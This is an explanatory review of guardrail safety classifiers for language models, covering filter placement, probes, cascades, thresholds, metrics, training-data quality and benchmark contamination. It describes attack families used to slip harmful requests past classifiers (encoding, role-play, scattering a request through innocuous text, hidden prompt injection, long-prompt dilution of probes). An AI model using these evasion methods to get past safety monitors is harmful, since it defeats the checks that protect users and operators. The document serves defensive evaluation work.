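# What determines how well guardrail safety classifiers withstand adversarial inputs

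## How guardrail classifiers work and how their performance is scored

A guardrail classifier is a model, separate from the main AI system, that labels the system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe so that the operator can block the unsafe ones. Companies add these classifiers to products that run on large language models because they cannot rely on the main model to refuse every harmful request. Some users write adversarial inputs, which are worded or altered to make a model misjudge them. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. The same techniques work against classifiers, but some classifiers resist them far better than others.

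### Where the classifier sits

The simplest arrangement is an input filter. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, describes how it works. The classifier first judges the query. If it finds the query unsafe, the system blocks it and returns a standard refusal. Otherwise, the query goes to the main model. An output filter checks the model's answer instead, either when it is complete or while the model is still producing it. Many systems use both types of filter.

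Whether a classifier filters inputs, outputs or both affects how often harmless users get a refusal. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, compared with the main model alone, adding the company's Llama Guard 3 classifier raised false refusals by 95% as an input filter, 25% as an output filter, and 102% as both. One likely reason the input filter caused more false refusals is that a harmless question can sound dangerous even when its answer is plainly safe.

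Separate filters for the prompt and the answer can also miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found that attackers got past such a pair by scattering a request through innocuous material, or by having the model answer in a code that means nothing without the question. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more computing power, and red-teamers (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query.

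### The main kinds

Among models that work on the text alone, small fine-tuned text classifiers need the least compute. Meta's Prompt Guard, which detects prompt attacks, has 86 million parameters. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters, on a public corpus of about 127,000 labelled examples. LeanGuard classifies a text in a single pass.

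Most of the well-known guards are larger. Their developers train an existing language model further on labelled examples until it answers a moderation instruction with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the original Llama Guard was built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Google's ShieldGemma from Gemma 2 in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and WildGuard from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. IBM's Granite Guardian has versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, *Granite Guardian*, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also presents a streaming variant that judges an answer token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the main model writes it.

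These classifiers learn what counts as harm from labelled examples, but some can also take new definitions later. Granite Guardian reads a short definition of the risk along with the content. Padhi and colleagues designed this format, which resembles ShieldGemma's, so that operators can add risks that were not in the training data. Operators can also give a general model a whole written policy along with the content, and the model reasons from those rules to a label. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained for this use. Operators can change the policy by editing the document, without retraining the model. However, Maginative reported in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

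A linear probe works on the main model's activations, the numbers the model already computes for each token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues put the computation at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But probes can be fragile. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a simple probe on short prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). It missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those inside very long prompts. That probe averages its score over all tokens, so a long harmless text dilutes the effect of a short harmful passage.

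Operators often combine different kinds of classifier in a cascade. In the one Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe allows inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. The language model, which takes more compute than the probe, handled under 10% of inputs, yet the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

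### From a score to a decision

Underneath nearly all of these designs is a number, the score, and a cut-off, the threshold. The classifier flags an input whose score is at or above the threshold. Language-model guards hide this step, because by default they output a word. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for Taiwanese usage, points out that this amounts to a fixed threshold, and recovers a score from the probability of the first token. A common form of the calculation is:

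score = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Answering with the likelier word is the same as setting the threshold at 0.5. Nothing makes 0.5 the right value for a particular operator.

There are several ways to choose a threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two for each classifier it trains. The first maximises recall minus the false-positive rate. The second is the lowest score of any known harmful example, which guarantees zero misses on those examples but not on others. A single harmful example with an unusually low score can make this threshold so low that the classifier flags much of the harmless traffic. Kramár and colleagues instead weighted the errors, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses because attacks are rare. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the refusal rate, setting the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public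 collection of chatbot conversations.

The chosen threshold fixes the operating point, that is, the recall and the false-positive rate the classifier has in use.

### What each metric measures and hides

| Metric | Calculation | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true-positive rate) | Flagged harmful inputs ÷ all harmful inputs | The number of harmless inputs flagged along the way |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | 1 − recall | The same |
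| False-positive rate | Flagged harmless inputs ÷ all harmless inputs | Which harmless inputs went into the test |
| Precision | Flagged harmful inputs ÷ all flagged inputs | The harmful inputs that got through |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | The threshold, and the mix of harmful and harmless inputs |
| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one | Recall at any threshold an operator could afford |

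Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Recall also counts every harmful prompt equally, including those the main model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, separated the harmful prompts the model refused from those it answered and found that every monitor tested caught the refused prompts more often, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

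Reported miss rates also need checking, because a low one doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier blocked most harmful prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that one Granite Guardian version let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts but correctly blocked just 49.9%. For the remaining 37.6%, the classifier presumably gave no usable verdict, and an operator has to decide in advance how to handle such cases.

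The false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless inputs the test includes. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), thresholds that flagged around 1% of plain harmless prompts flagged 30 to 40% of harmless prompts with altered wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports similar rates, with its probes flagging 29 to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful.

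A classifier can have high precision because it rarely flags anything. In a comparison of 15 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 97% but a recall of 17%. Precision also depends on the share of inputs that are harmful. Granite Guardian had a precision of 91% on a collection in which 16% of prompts were malicious, and 40% on another in which 3.5% were, although its recall rose slightly. The published figures imply that its false-positive rate rose from about 1.9% to 5.2%. Even if that rate had stayed at 1.9%, precision would have dropped to about 65% because a smaller share of the prompts was malicious.

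F1 also has this dependence, and it varies with the choice of threshold. For the largest ShieldGemma on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Padhi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.880. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an F1 of 0.729 for the same model and dataset. The most likely explanation for the difference in F1 is a different threshold or instruction.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, the choice of mode changes its F1 score from 68.9 to 82.8 out of 100. Its headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. Using either mode on every benchmark gives an average of about 86, which is the relevant figure for an operator who must pick one.

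AUROC avoids the threshold problem by averaging over all thresholds, most of which would not be used in practice. In Karne's tests, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on indirectly worded harmful requests, but it caught 54% of those requests at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

### Why recall needs a fixed, low false-positive rate

Harmful requests are a small part of ordinary traffic, so most of the prompts a classifier flags can be harmless even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful, and that a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 8% of the 10,890 flagged prompts are actually harmful.

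Perfect recall would raise the share of flagged prompts that are harmful to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts can also overstate performance. The classifier would have an F1 of 0.94 on such a benchmark, but its F1 on the stream of a million is 0.15.

An operator therefore has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, then check how much recall remains at that limit. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) fine-tuned a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. At its default threshold, it had 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false-positive rate. When they tightened the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate, recall fell to 13.8%. With the reasoning step switched off, recall was 40.0% at the same false-positive rate. Chegini and colleagues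 attribute the loss to reasoning pushing the scores towards 0 or 1, so that wrong verdicts look as confident as right ones and no threshold separates them well.

Na found the same pattern between two different models. LeanGuard and a larger reasoning guard had nearly equal F1 scores, at 82.9 and 82.1, but at a 1% false-positive rate LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the larger model's was 10.1%.

Published detection rates are comparable only if they use the same false-positive rate, measured on the same unit. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a probe detected 93.1% of harmful stretches in records of AI agents at work, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign records. That is a strong result for its purpose, but it can't be compared with recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1% on single prompts. Measuring low rates also requires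 large samples. In a set of 1,000 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is one prompt, so the measured rate depends heavily on chance. Karne used 10,000 harmless prompts to set a 1% threshold, which left 100 prompts above it.

### Adversarial inputs, by form and by content

The attacks in the research literature fall into a few families:

- Altered spelling changes characters or spacing while a person can still make out the text.
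- Encoding puts the request into a cipher or some other notation that the main model can decode.
- Role-play or professional framing wraps the request in a story, a persona or a plausible job.
- Machine-found text comes from an automated search for strings that change a model's response, and often looks like nonsense.
- Multi-turn requests start harmlessly and approach the real aim over several messages.
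- Hidden instructions sit in a web page or document that the model processes, and are meant to override what the user or operator asked for (prompt injection).

Attackers can also make a guard block harmless requests, as *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) showed with guards for images and text.

An input can be unfamiliar to a classifier in form or in content. It is unfamiliar in form when it disguises a known harm in a way that the training data did not include. Karne isolated this case by rewriting 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. Language-model judges and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. At a constant threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. The main model's answers suggest that the indirect requests still sought the original harm rather than something milder. It answered 344 of the requests only in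 a softer wording, and for 297 of those, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request.

Unfamiliar content is a kind of harm that the classifier never learned, even if the input states it plainly. For example, an instruction telling an AI agent to misuse one of its tools may not fit violence, hatred or any other category in a chat-safety policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of hidden instructions aimed at agents. The rates of false blocks were nearly the same (9% and 10%).

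Unfamiliar form and unfamiliar content need different fixes. Adding disguised versions of known harms to the training data can help with unfamiliar form, while unfamiliar content calls for a new policy category and examples of it. Real failures often involve both. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful queries, which were both specialised in subject and heavily disguised, so an operator can't determine from that figure alone which fix to try.

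### Four factors and what each one moves

Four factors mainly determine how well a classifier withstands adversarial inputs, and each affects the measurements differently. Poor training data lowers recall, raises the false-positive rate, or does both, even on familiar kinds of input. When Na deliberately flipped training labels, LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% flipped. As a classifier ages relative to current attacks, it misses more newly collected attacks, while its score on the original test set stays the same. Poor fit to the domain often appears first in the false-positive rate on the domain's own harmless traffic. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier with no training for the task flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions, or 36%. Rigorous testing by attackers makes the next successful attack harder, provided the developers fix the flaws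 it reveals. Anthropic's team measures that difficulty as serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, and found one in about 198,000 attempts on its production system.

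## Checking the quality of the training data

Training data can matter more than the choice of base model. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a classifier of the same name, trained on 86,759 newly assembled items. Swapping in other base models made little difference to the scores. On disguised prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 85.5 out of 100, while Llama Guard 2, an earlier guard of similar size, reached 46.1. Part of that gap exists because the test favored WildGuard: the research team produced the test prompts with the same methods as the training prompts.

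"Data quality" is too vague to inspect as a whole, but it has six parts that a developer can check one at a time.

| Part | How a defect shows in the errors | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Many apparent errors turn out, on reading, to be right | Relabel a random sample from each class without seeing the original labels |
| Consistent written policy | Errors cluster on one topic or one source dataset | Have two people label the same borderline items from the policy alone |
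| Coverage | Recall is good overall but very low for one harm type or attack form | Count examples, and measure recall, for each pairing of harm type and attack form |
| Harmless look-alikes | False positives on innocent prompts with alarming words or an odd format | For each group of harmful examples, look for harmless ones with the same vocabulary and form |
| Class balance | Most errors go the same way | Count labels within each topic and form as well as overall |
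| Duplicates | High test scores, then worse results on new prompts | Search for near-identical texts within the training set and between it and the test set |

### The policy behind the labels

Whether a label is correct depends on the written policy it is meant to follow. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a classifier to catch only chemical-weapons content. A request for help with counterfeiting money is therefore labeled harmless in its training data, though it would be labeled harmful in most general safety datasets.

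Public datasets also differ in what they count as unsafe, though less visibly. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which compares moderation models on seven benchmarks, keeps each benchmark's own labels for this reason. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching the 8-billion-parameter model from loose to strict mode raises its F1 on the Aegis dataset from 76.0 to 91.4 but lowers it on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 81.3 to 68.8, because the two datasets draw the line between safe and unsafe content in different places.

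Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained the same base model with the same recipe on each of three datasets. The model trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 82.3 on ToxicChat's test set and 73.4 on WildGuard's. The model trained on WildGuard's data had an F1 of 68.0 on ToxicChat's test set and 89.1 on WildGuard's. Differences in the datasets' policies probably explain some of these gaps, and differences in coverage the rest, since WildGuard's data contain many more disguised prompts.

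A developer who pools such datasets trains on contradictory labels. The classifier may learn an imprecise compromise between the labelling schemes, or it may learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine datasets more carefully. It reduced the overlapping categories to 15, then relabelled every item under the new scheme, because translating the old labels directly would have introduced errors.

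A classifier can inherit an idea of harm from its base model. Sharma and colleagues got their best results from a model with no safety training, and suggest that safety training teaches a broader idea of harm than their narrow policy. For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues got better results from an instruction-tuned base, but their target was general harm, which is closer to what safety training teaches.

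### What label errors do to a test

Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and annotators mislabel 5% of each group. They mark 5 harmful prompts as harmless and 45 harmless ones as harmful. The set now has 140 prompts labelled harmful, of which 95 are. A perfect classifier flags those 95 and passes the other 45, so its apparent recall is 95 ÷ 140, or 68%. Its apparent F1 is 0.79.

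Label errors distort measured recall more when harmful prompts are rarer. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, flipping 5% of the labels in each group would give a perfect classifier an apparent recall of 95%. If only 1% of prompts are harmful, flipping 1% of the labels in each group would lower its apparent recall to 50%.

The example also shows that an auditor should focus on the "harmful" labels, about 32% of which are wrong, against 0.6% of the "harmless" ones. A random sample of 50 prompts labeled "harmful" would contain about 16 errors, compared with two or three in a sample of 50 from the whole set and probably none in 50 prompts labeled "harmless".

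Even rare labeling errors in the harmless set can distort the classifier's threshold. Suppose an operator allows the classifier to flag at most 0.1% of supposedly harmless traffic, but 0.2% of that traffic is harmful. A perfect classifier would have to let half of those harmful prompts through to stay within the limit.

### What label errors do in training

Random errors do less damage in training than in testing. If an input is truly harmful with probability p, and annotators flip 5% of labels at random, the chance that it carries the label "harmful" is:

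0.05 + 0.90 × p

This still rises with p and equals 0.5 when p is 0.5. With enough data, a classifier can therefore rank inputs correctly and make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5. That fits the small losses Na measured after flipping LeanGuard's training labels.

One-sided labeling errors shift the classifier's decisions. If annotators mark 20% of harmless inputs as harmful but never mark harmful inputs as harmless, the expression becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × p. It reaches 0.5 when p is only 0.375, so the classifier flags more borderline inputs. Resetting the threshold can undo this.

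Changing the classifier's decision threshold can't fix labeling errors that depend on content. If annotators mark every mention of a certain drug as harmful, the classifier learns to do the same, and more data labeled that way reinforces the error. If the same annotators label the test set, the classifier's mistakes will be counted as correct.

### How many labels are wrong

Few teams publish an error rate for their labels, and most published figures measure how often two labellers disagree. For *WildGuard*, human annotators labelled a sample of 500 training items that GPT-4 had already labelled. The majority human vote matched GPT-4's label on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals.

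Some of those disagreements have no clear right answer. On WildGuard's test set, Fleiss' kappa among the three annotators (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. This may be one reason why the three best classifiers all had F1 scores between 75 and 78 on response harm. A score in the high seventies could be close to the highest possible with such labels.

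*Protect* (2025) reports a larger figure. A "teacher" model rechecked the original labels and changed about 21% of them, mostly from failing to passing. If the teacher was right, the original labels would have taught a classifier to flag too much. The true error rate could be lower than 21%, since the teacher makes mistakes too.

Knowing who labelled a dataset matters even when the dataset has a good reputation. *GLiGuard* (2026) reuses WildGuard's training labels unchanged and calls them human-annotated, although language models and a moderation service supplied many of them. In GLiGuard's data, every prompt labelled "safe" is also labelled "benign" for harm type and for jailbreak strategy, with no further check, so a prompt wrongly labelled "safe" ends up with three wrong labels.

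Relabelling everything by hand is expensive, so most teams use models to find suspect labels. For *VModA* (2025), a study of image moderation, annotators reviewed items where at least three models contradicted the original label. The team reported the inconsistencies to the datasets' publishers, who confirmed some of them. The *Triaging Threats* team accepted a label only when three models agreed on both the verdict and the category. This settled 20,133 items, and the team sent the disputed items to human annotators.

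Agreement among models is least reliable as evidence of a correct label when the request is disguised, because the disguise may fool all of them. An audit should therefore include some items on which the models agreed. Deleting suspect items can also remove correctly labelled ones. *SafeLens* (2026) acknowledges this risk in filtering a video dataset in which it found clearly wrong labels. The correctly labelled items lost this way could well include the unusual examples that a classifier most needs.

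An audit's design also affects how many errors it finds. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses two procedures to check image labels. In one, annotators see the image and the policy and choose a label themselves. In the other, they also see the existing label and say whether it is reasonable. The second procedure probably finds fewer errors, because people tend to accept a defensible answer they have already been shown. A sample of 500 with 8% disagreement gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether a full relabelling is worthwhile.

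### Coverage and harmless look-alikes

Counting examples separately by harm type and by attack form can hide missing combinations. A dataset may have plenty of role-play and fraud examples but no fraud disguised as role-play. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, check for this when they add a new attack form to the training data of Sangfor Technologies' commercial guardrail. They require the new form to appear with all ten of their harm categories, and they send the batch back for more examples if it doesn't.

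Harmless examples need the same variety. If every disguised prompt in the training data is harmful, a classifier can score well by flagging every disguised prompt. WildGuard's data include 11,411 standalone prompts that are disguised but harmless and 11,289 that are disguised and harmful. The Qwen team wrote pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as a question about making a cake and one about making a weapon, so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a warning sign.

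How harmless training examples should resemble harmful ones depends on whether the new data covers an attack form or a harm category. When Ming and colleagues add an attack form, most of the harmless examples are ordinary requests rewritten in that form, and 20–30% are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. When they add a harm category, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones. For gambling, these are questions about fraud detection or addiction. If the harmless examples were on other topics, the classifier could tell the two groups apart by topic alone.

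Look-alikes are also the hardest examples to label. Ming and colleagues note that a general-purpose judge tends to flag both a betting guide and an anti-gambling warning, or to clear both. Instead, they write two checklists for each scenario, one to find legitimate material among the examples labelled harmful and one to find disguised harm among those labelled harmless.

### Class balance and duplicates

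The ratio of safe to unsafe training examples affects how readily a classifier flags inputs. The Qwen team found that doubling the number of safe examples from an even split made the model reclassify some borderline prompts from unsafe to safe. (The Qwen report later describes its "strict" model as the one trained with extra safe examples, which contradicts this and is probably a slip.) In theory, doubling the safe examples halves the classifier's odds of "unsafe", so an input that would have scored 0.5 scores 0.33. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 would then restore the original decisions.

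Changing the classifier's threshold can't correct an imbalance within a topic. If nearly all the training prompts about gambling are harmful, the classifier learns to flag the subject itself, and raising the threshold to compensate lowers recall on other topics. An overall 50:50 split between harmful and harmless prompts can hide many such imbalances.

Duplicates give extra weight to whatever they contain. They also inflate test scores when copies appear in both the training and test sets. The usual cause is augmentation, in which a developer makes many variants of each seed prompt by translating, paraphrasing or disguising it. If each seed has ten variants and a random 20% of all prompts go into the test set, the chance that a test prompt has no variant of the same seed in the training set is 0.2 to the ninth power, or about one in two million. The test then mostly measures whether the classifier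 recognises seeds it has already seen. Keeping all the variants of a seed in the same set avoids the problem. Near-duplicates are also an easy way to find label errors, since two nearly identical prompts with different labels are worth rechecking.

### Human, real and synthetic data

Human annotators can apply a policy with judgement, but they are slow, and the final labels depend on how a team combines their votes. For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues collected three annotations for each of 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They made two sets of labels, one that required two votes to mark an item "unsafe" and another that required only one. If each annotator independently misjudged 10% of items, the one-vote rule would mark 27% of harmless items as unsafe and miss 0.1% of harmful ones. The two-vote rule would mislabel 2.8% of each.

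To get more from a limited budget, the team later sent annotators the 1,000 items on which the current model was least certain. This finds borderline cases efficiently, but it misses the model's confident mistakes, such as labeling a well-disguised harmful input as safe.

Real user traffic shows how people write, but it contains few attacks. According to *RSafe* (2025), 7.10% of the 10,166 samples in ToxicChat are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. That is about 180 jailbreaks, too few to cover many combinations of harm and form. Real prompts also come without labels. *WildGuard* labelled its real prompts with OpenAI's moderation service, which had an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat in the paper's own tests.

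Synthetic data can fill almost any gap in a training set, but the weaknesses of the model that generates it carry over. The Qwen team assembled over 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples and translated content into 15 more languages. Because safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, the team used models without that training. Ming and colleagues twice failed to produce adequate data for attacks in a less widely used language, which they attribute to their generators' poor command of such languages.

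Labels on generated examples need checking too. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), from Apple, treats all such labels as unreliable until they are cleaned, and warns that synthetic text may lack the complexity and noise of real text. *BARRED* (2026) generates data from a written policy and has language models debate whether each label is correct. Removing either the debate or the step that breaks the policy into separate dimensions made the data worse. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on data made with both steps, matched or beat much larger models on four custom policies.

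The WildGuard team compared the sources by removing one at a time and retraining. The scores are F1 on harmful prompts.

| Training data | Public benchmarks | WildGuard test, disguised prompts | WildGuard test, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 86.1 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Without synthetic disguised prompts | 84.6 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
| Without synthetic plain prompts | 83.6 | 85.7 | 89.8 |
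| Without real user prompts | 83.9 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Without annotator-written prompts | 84.8 | 84.5 | 86.8 |

The real prompts made up 1,888 of the 86,759 items, about 2%. Removing them lowered the score on the real prompts in ToxicChat by 10.3 points. The loss of volume was too small to explain this drop, so it must come from what the prompts contain. The 8.4-point drop on disguised prompts is harder to interpret because the same process generated the test prompts and the removed training prompts. Removing the synthetic plain prompts, by contrast, slightly raised the score on WildGuard's own test.

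*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents, also reports that models trained on two data sources together generalised better than models trained on either alone. The combined set was larger, so the improvement could have come from the variety of the data, its volume, or both.

### How Anthropic made the data for Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues relied mainly on synthetic data built around a written policy, which they call a "constitution". It lists forbidden and allowed kinds of content in plain language. The version for chemical weapons forbids, among other things, producing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows school chemistry, common medicines and many subjects unrelated to chemistry.

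The team then built the training set in stages:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, without training to refuse, writes requests for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the requests.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals.
4. Automatic transformations produce variants by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreak techniques while keeping the meaning.
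5. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which come from outside contractors and not from customers' conversations.

For some versions, a model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

The most informative ablation removed the synthetic examples of allowed content and kept the ordinary harmless pool. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by more than 40%. They help the classifier catch attacks because the team sets its threshold to keep false positives below a limit. A classifier that scores innocent chemistry questions low can meet that limit with a lower threshold, which catches more attacks. The comparison did not hold training set size constant, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

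In a second ablation, the team removed one group of allowed content at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, or harmful subjects outside chemistry. Each removal hurt performance, especially for the output classifier. In other tests at a fixed false-positive rate, recall generally rose with more training data and more kinds of transformation.

The machine-written attacks improved the first system, but the team left them out of the later chemical-weapons system because the supposedly benign examples among them were too close to forbidden content and made the labels noisier. The team advises keeping a generated attack only if it gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, and discarding "benign" examples near the boundary. Discarding those examples is in tension with the case for look-alikes, but the two can be reconciled if the policy is precise enough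 to show whether each example is allowed.

### Why training only on mistakes backfires

Ming and colleagues tested whether the examples a classifier gets wrong are the most useful ones to train on. They used a batch of 4,000 synthetic examples about gambling, half harmful and half harmless. They ran the deployed model on each example eight times and counted the example as hard if the model was ever wrong or if its average confidence was 0.8 or lower. They then retrained on different selections and tested on 357 harmful and 399 harmless prompts, drawn mainly from real traffic.

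| Examples used from the new batch | Number | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed model) | 0 | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Full batch | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Hard, plus easy ones at a higher rate from the harmful side | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| Hard, plus easy ones at a higher rate from the harmless side | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

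The deployed model missed more than half of the harmful gambling prompts, so most of the hard examples were gambling content labeled "harmful". A new model trained only on the hard examples flagged more than four times as many harmless prompts as the model trained on the full batch. The team trains each version from the base model, so the new model did not inherit the old one's leniency, which the extra harmful examples might otherwise have offset.

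Favouring harmless examples in the selection lowered the false-positive rate to 1.50%. A larger selection, which added 900 easy examples and sampled harmful ones at a higher rate, still gave a false-positive rate of 8.02%, so the size of the selection doesn't explain the result.

Role-play prompts showed the reverse pattern. The deployed model flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones, so the hard examples were mostly harmless. Training on the hard examples alone gave a recall of 89.37% and a false-positive rate of 3.11%, compared with 97.62% and 1.40% for the full batch. The paper reports an F1 of 89.37 for the hard-only model, identical to its recall, but the two rates and the size of the test set imply about 93.6. Dropping the easy examples therefore probably lowered F1 by closer to five points than the nine reported.

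The classifier trained on the selected gambling batch made only nine fewer errors on 756 test prompts than the one trained on the full batch, a difference that could be due to chance. For role-play, the two scored almost the same, at 98.44 and 98.46. Selection mainly helps by making the training set smaller, and the saving adds up because the team trains on the retained examples again in every later round.

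## Testing on attacks the classifier has not seen

A classifier can do very well on a benchmark and still miss many attacks that come from elsewhere. With a random 10% of the examples held back for testing, the detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) was 100% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types left out of training. The prompts come from shared templates, and 70.1% of the randomly held-back ones began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

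Several problems can inflate a benchmark score, and they need different tests.

| Problem | What the classifier has learned | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The test prompts themselves, or close copies | Search the training data for near-duplicates |
| Overfitting to a benchmark's style | The wording and format typical of that benchmark | Score the classifier on privately written prompts |
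| Dataset shortcuts | Signs of which dataset a prompt came from | Leave one dataset out of training and test on it |

### Searching for copies

The simplest search looks for exact matches, ignoring capitals and spacing. A near-duplicate search splits each text into overlapping runs of a few words and compares them. A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct runs two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both.

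*Gate AI* (2026) uses this measure to estimate how much near-duplicates add to a detector's score. The team groups prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, then runs cross-validation twice, with each part of the data taking a turn as the test set. The first run splits the prompts individually, so near-duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets. The second keeps each group together. If the first score is clearly higher, leakage is the likely reason.

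Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier whose training data contained 899 of the 900 test items in the PL-Guard benchmark. They had added the benchmark's files to the training pool as an ordinary source, and they dropped PL-Guard from the evaluation once they noticed the overlap.

Partial overlap between training and test data is harder to interpret. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched the training data of their own Russian and English guardrail for test examples. They found copies of 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set, 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set and 10.0% of the S-Eval attack set. The copies made little difference to the scores they could check. Removing 199 exact matches from Aegis left F1 at 0.823, and the strictest removal rule lowered it to 0.809. Removing the one affected attack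 family from S-Eval lowered recall from 0.806 to 0.784.

The team can't check the Russian injection set this way. The guardrail missed only 4 of its 4,417 attacks, so recall stays close to 100% whichever items the team removes. The team therefore advises against treating that recall as an independent estimate.

A search that finds no overlap doesn't prove that the test is clean. In the same study, an English injection set is a translation of the Russian one, but the search found only 0.07% overlap because it compares words within a single language. Oblakov and colleagues planted full copies and copies shortened by a fifth to check that their search could find them. Planting translated and paraphrased copies would show how many of those it misses.

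Outsiders can search a classifier's training data only if its developer publishes it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 prompt-injection detectors but could audit the training data of only two.

### Resemblance without copying

PIGuard, one of those two, shows that a classifier can benefit from a benchmark even if it has not seen the test attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. It caught only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent's work with email, banking and similar tools.

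PIGuard's training data include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which contain most of the text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none of the attacks in its test half. The 95.1% is for the test half alone, and the figure for both halves together is 97.9%. So exact copies of attacks account for very little of PIGuard's lead on BIPIA. Most of the lead probably comes from training on inputs that resemble the test inputs.

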